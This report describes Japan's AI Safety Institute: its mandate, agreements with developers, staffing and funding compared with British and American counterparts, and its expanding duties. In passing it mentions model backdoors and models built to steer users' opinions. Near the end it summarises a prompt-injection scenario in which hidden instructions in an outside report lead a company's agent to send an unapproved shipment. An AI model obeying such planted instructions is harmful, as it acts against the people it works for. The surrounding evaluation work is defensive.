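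J-AISI kept its name and its wider field of work. It still works on bias, which the British institute has given up. Fairness is one of the ten subjects in J-AISI's guide, and bias has its own group in the benchmark project. J-AISI did not need a new name to work on cyberattacks, because its definition of safety already included security. In practice it has moved toward security like the others, and by May 2026 the project that began as a safety benchmark had "safety and security" in its title.

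J-AISI's guide defines AI safety broadly enough to include security. Companies on the task force said that in practice people often treat the two as separate subjects, with different tests and different people in charge. Some members thought it would be clearer to keep them apart.

South Korea shares Japan's interest in how models behave in languages other than English. On October 8 and 9, 2026, the two countries' institutes held their first joint technical workshop, with 30 researchers and engineers. On the first day, the Koreans presented their policy research and model evaluations, and the Japanese presented their work with industry. On the second day, they discussed the Japanese benchmark and ways to test models across languages and cultures. The Koreans also explained how they attack models that handle more than text, which the worked example in Japan's red-teaming guide leaves out.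 According to 春夏冬, J-AISI's announcement mentioned no signed agreement or plan for a joint project.

### Agreements with developers and first tests

J-AISI signed its memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic on October 29, 2025. They agreed to exchange information and good practice on how companies can evaluate the abilities, limits and risks of AI models, to keep discussing new developments in AI, and to support work on tools and benchmarks for international use. Japan AISI's official summary, *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025), does not mention access to models before release, which the American institute's agreements provided.

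Japan AISI called the memorandum a first step towards wider cooperation with developers. In November the memorandum led to a briefing on Anthropic's report about the Chinese-backed hacking campaign that the Cabinet Office later cited. Japan AISI signed a similar memorandum with OpenAI in May 2026.

In slides that month, Murakami argued for hands-on testing. Murakami cited Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model because of its hacking abilities, and noted that the British institute was already testing a range of models.

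By October J-AISI had published a test of how well AI models can develop code for cyberattacks. GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download, averaged 2.80 points out of 16, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 5.22. J-AISI called the ability of open-weight models "limited". Running its own test was a change from writing guides for others, though the test could not have served as a check before release, at least for GLM-5.2.

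## Whether its resources matched its tasks

About 30 people could carry out J-AISI's founding duties, though slowly. They could not also test advanced AI models themselves, which the government wanted them to do from December 2025, and the Cabinet Office said so in writing in early 2026.

### The Cabinet Office's assessment

Japan's Cabinet Office first listed J-AISI's weaknesses in its response to the ruling party's recommendation, then revised the list for its April plan. It wrote that J-AISI had too few research staff and too little equipment to build evaluation tools or run evaluations itself. Institutes abroad had their own test environments and computing power, and they tested frontier models before release.

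The Cabinet Office also thought J-AISI should be directing the national research institutes, which have much of Japan's knowledge of AI safety. Instead, J-AISI was only using its partners' results and had recently begun paying companies to do work for it. For example, it gave NII's dataset to other countries and published its contractors' testing tool, both under its own name.

Security was another gap. J-AISI had not checked models for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave when it receives a particular input. It also had not tested whether someone had designed a model to malfunction or to steer its users' opinions.

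The Cabinet Office wrote that, as a result, J-AISI produced only guides for companies. This is a little unfair, because the same April plan credited J-AISI with leading the international network's work on joint tests, and J-AISI's output also included a tool built by contractors. By October 2026 J-AISI had also published its own test of models' hacking abilities. None of this work covered backdoors.

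In the earlier paper, the Cabinet Office blamed the shortage of staff and money only for J-AISI's narrow output. By April it blamed the shortage for all the weaknesses. METI had made a similar diagnosis in January. The shortage explains the missing test equipment well, but not why J-AISI could not direct the research institutes. Hiring more people would not give J-AISI that authority, because the partnership agreement does not put it in charge of the institutes' work.

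These critics all had an interest in stressing what J-AISI lacked. The Cabinet Office was asking other ministries for staff, and METI was justifying a new project. On November 26, 2025, about three weeks before the LDP issued its recommendation, J-AISI's director, Murakami, briefed the party's subcommittee on strengthening the institute. The LDP's *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026), a white paper on AI policy, lists the briefing among its meetings. Still, the comparison with Britain largely supports their criticism.

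### Compared with Britain and the United States

Most of the figures below come from the Cabinet Office, which used British figures from September 2025 and American ones from 2024. The second American staff figure is from J-AISI's March 2026 report.

| | J-AISI | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 31, including shared posts (April 2026) | Over 200 (September 2025); target of 300 | About 30 (2024), with a target of 80; about 60 (March 2026 report) |
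| Specialists | No separate figure | 90 (September 2025) | No separate figure |
| Money | 380 million yen for January 2025 to March 2026 | £100 million in initial funding, about 20 billion yen | $10 million for fiscal 2024, about 1.5 billion yen |
| Computing power | No test environment of its own (April 2026) | Priority access (September 2025) | No separate figure |
| Access to models | Cooperation memoranda with Anthropic (October 2025) and OpenAI (May 2026) | Privileged access to leading models (September 2025) | Agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for testing before release |

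The British institute's specialists, who included university professors and former Google and OpenAI employees, outnumbered J-AISI's entire staff by about three to one. The £100 million was the British institute's initial funding, not a yearly budget, so comparing it with J-AISI's 380 million yen does not show how much more Britain spends each year.

The two American staff figures differ, but both could be right because the American institute planned to grow and Japan AISI did not separately date its figure of 60. By the newer figure, J-AISI was half the size of its American counterpart, though CAISI was not large by either figure. In November 2026, ABC News still called it tiny in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). CAISI had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had staff reporting to the White House, which raised concerns about its independence.

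J-AISI's finances changed in January 2026, when the Cabinet Office transferred the 8.8 billion yen from the supplementary budget. That is nearly six times the American institute's budget for fiscal 2024 and more than two-fifths of the British institute's initial funding. These comparisons overstate J-AISI's resources, because it has to share the money with AIST and contractors and the funding does not renew. Even so, by the spring J-AISI lacked staff more than money. The Cabinet Office put its staff at 31 both before and after the transfer.

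### What a larger budget does not solve

In its March 2026 report, J-AISI wrote that AI specialists were scarce in Japan and abroad, and that civil-service limits on what it could offer them made the problem worse. The government planned for METI and IPA to change IPA's salary scales and rules so that J-AISI could offer high and flexible salaries. The LDP was still asking for such salaries in its May 2026 white paper, which suggests that the change had not happened yet or had not gone far enough.

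Better pay would help J-AISI compete for specialists, but it would not increase the number of specialists available. In an April 2026 summary of advice from its working groups, the Cabinet Office recorded one member's complaint that companies train people in this field and then lose them to firms that pay more. The member wanted the work to become a proper career path. The Cabinet Office took up the idea and proposed organising J-AISI so that a period there would help a researcher's career.

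Japan divides policy and technical work between the ministries and J-AISI. J-AISI pointed out that Britain had put its institute inside a ministry, so one organisation decides on both policy and technology. The European Commission has a single team that handles the law and also promotes the use of AI. J-AISI also noted that companies now replace AI products every few months. A slow decision may therefore concern a model that few people still use.

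The partners' different information rules and systems matter little for a public guide but a lot for testing. A developer handing over an unreleased model or a ministry reporting a cyberattack will want to know exactly who can see what they share. The Cabinet Office proposed using Japan's security clearance system to control sensitive information. That could settle who has access, but the partner institutes would still need compatible systems to work on the information together.

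### The case for a small hub

Japan does not have to copy Britain. The aim in Murakami's (村上) March 2026 slides, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート 2026年度以降の活動の方向性について*, is for J-AISI to do its own AI testing, but with benchmarks it is building with industry. Among its partners, AIST already has experts on robots and NII has experts on Japanese-language data. If J-AISI hired them away, it would grow but its partners would lose that expertise.

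The people the Cabinet Office consulted before its April plan wanted to keep the variety of the institutes' research while strengthening the overall effort around J-AISI. One working group member thought Japan's people and money for AI safety were too scattered and that J-AISI should be the centre, but did not want everything to move there.

The American institute's testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic also show that a small body can get access to frontier models. But both companies are American, and Japan cannot expect its institute to have the same influence over them.

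J-AISI's own record is mixed. The hub worked well where a partner already had something to offer, as with NII's dataset and the international tests, but less well for deciding what Japan needed. A hub can pass on what its partners choose to study, but it cannot fill a gap such as backdoor testing unless it can commission the research or do it itself. In April 2026, more than two years after J-AISI opened, the Cabinet Office was still planning to map what each partner did and look for gaps, a basic task for a hub. The consultations had also produced a request for another basic need, a regular forum where the partners could speak frankly.

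The planned tests would also demand much more of the centre. Murakami's slides describe a company's AI agent that reads outside reports, plans production and ships goods. An attacker hides instructions in one of the reports, and the agent sends out a shipment that nobody approved. A tester has to check whether the agent met its goal, what it did at each step, and how the company would respond after something went wrong.

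Another example is a care robot that guides visitors around a building. It must avoid the escalator when pushing someone in a wheelchair, but when accompanying a child, it should take the child's hand and lead them to the escalator. J-AISI wants to generate many such scenes in 3D and test whether the robot behaves properly in each. AIST can help with the robots, but J-AISI still needs people to choose the scenes, run the tests and judge the results. The hub is a good reason to want fewer than 200 people, but it doesn't justify staying at 30.

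### The search for staff in 2026

J-AISI moved quickly to recruit. Japan AISI issued an edition of its guide for applicants and secondees on December 26, 2025, a week after the prime minister's instruction. In mid-February officials began asking the ministries for people. They wanted 13 secondees, a number that was still under discussion in April:

- five to write guides for fields such as health care, robotics, finance and education, and to work on data quality and certification;
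- three for AI security and national security;
- three for administration, including budgets, contracts and personnel;
- one to work with foreign institutes;
- one to survey how people use AI, including improper uses.

To double its staff, J-AISI had to find about 30 people. If all 13 secondees came, it would still need about 17 more. Those 17 matter most for the new tasks, because none of the secondees' job descriptions mentions testing models, though the security posts might include some testing. The Cabinet Office said J-AISI was hiring mainly researchers and engineers.

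The ministries were to send their 13 people between April and July 2026 for one or two years. Unless the ministries extended the postings, all 13 would leave by about July 2028, and J-AISI would have to replace them while still trying to grow.

The Cabinet Office's roadmap has two stages, one to fiscal 2026 and one to fiscal 2028, and two staffing levels, 60 and 100, that appear to match them. If so, J-AISI has until March 2027 to reach 60, although the first AI Basic Plan had promised to double its staff "immediately". It then has until March 2029 to reach 100, which is half the prime minister's goal of 200 and a third of Britain's target. If it kept adding 20 people a year, as the second stage requires, J-AISI would not reach 200 until 2034.

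In July Japan AISI published an overview that names its director, three deputy directors and an executive officer but gives no staff total. The latest clear evidence of staff numbers is therefore still the March figure of about 30, which predates the secondees' planned arrival and so can't be used to judge whether the recruitment drive worked.

The plan to make the Cabinet Office a joint supervisor of J-AISI's work was also unresolved. The Cabinet Office had said that the government needed to consider the necessary change in the law by the end of the spring. When the LDP repeated its demands for J-AISI in May, it mentioned the British benchmark, secondments, pay and secure funding, but not joint supervision. Instead, it proposed at least doubling the staff of the Cabinet Office's AI policy office and considering gradually merging its functions with the Digital Agency's. Since the Digital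 Agency already supervises IPA together with METI, such a merger could give the officials who make AI policy some formal control over J-AISI, but it could take years.

Funding is the more urgent problem. METI's supplementary-budget project for J-AISI ends in March 2027, when the institute is supposed to have 60 people. The Cabinet Office's regular budget request for fiscal 2026, 680 million yen, was less than a tenth of the one-off sum. Unless the fiscal 2027 budget provides much more, J-AISI could struggle to offer specialists lasting jobs.

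### A longer list of tasks

The government gave J-AISI more to do while the institute was looking for staff. The Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), which replaced the first plan in July 2026, said the government had strengthened J-AISI and needed to strengthen it further. The government promised to recruit more people with technical expertise and to prepare the environments for testing AI, but its measures for J-AISI set no staff number and did not mention joint supervision.

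The plan is more specific about J-AISI's tasks than about its staffing. J-AISI is to test highly capable frontier models to deter threats to national security. It is also to assess how good models are at hacking, as part of a wider effort to protect government systems and critical infrastructure. The government also wants it at the centre of work on guardrails, on tracing what AI systems do, and on sharing information in a crisis. Ministries are supposed to use its results to improve their rules and the way they work, which would give the tests a purpose that J-AISI's guides often lacked. The plan makes the communications ministry jointly responsible for strengthening J-AISI, alongside METI and the Cabinet Office. That may bring in more expertise, but it adds another ministry to a system that J-AISI already found slow.

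In addition, the LDP wanted the education ministry to set up a working group with J-AISI on guidelines for companies that supply AI to schools. It also wanted the government to use J-AISI's knowledge and contacts to help banks and infrastructure operators deal with models such as Anthropic's Mythos.

Members of the Cabinet Office's working group had already questioned whether J-AISI could do so much. Some wanted it to set priorities, since even a larger staff could finish only a limited amount of work by a given date. One member said the public might expect J-AISI to relieve its worries about AI, but doubted how far the institute could do this with its current resources. Another suggested that the Cabinet Office's AI policy office might have to do this work instead. Members also disagreed over the aim itself, with one arguing that the government should tell people accurately where the risks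 are and let them decide whether to use AI.

Members also discussed national security. One thought it debatable whether J-AISI should deal with it, and saw the institute's role as technical support. Another, apparently speaking for J-AISI, said the institute had spent most of its first two years on companies' concerns. This member wanted to combine the work for the public, companies and government in J-AISI, because Japan had too few specialists to do the three separately. Combining the work would make better use of those specialists, but it would add to J-AISI's already long list of tasks.

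A change in the law may soon add to the institute's work as well. On November 11, 2026, another Cabinet Office working group discussed a draft that would require companies with AI above a certain level of capability to take safety measures. According to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026), the companies would report to the government, which could make recommendations and issue orders backed by penalties. Under the current law, the government can only investigate and give guidance or advice.

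Britain's much larger institute faces a related problem. Taylor (2026) wrote in *The UK's AI Security Institute* that it keeps Britain in touch with the United States and China as they develop more powerful agents, but must proceed carefully as calls for regulation grow. Japanese officials who wanted to order a developer to make a model safer would need technical evidence that the model was unsafe. J-AISI would be the obvious source of that evidence, and a company facing a penalty would have good reason to challenge its tests.
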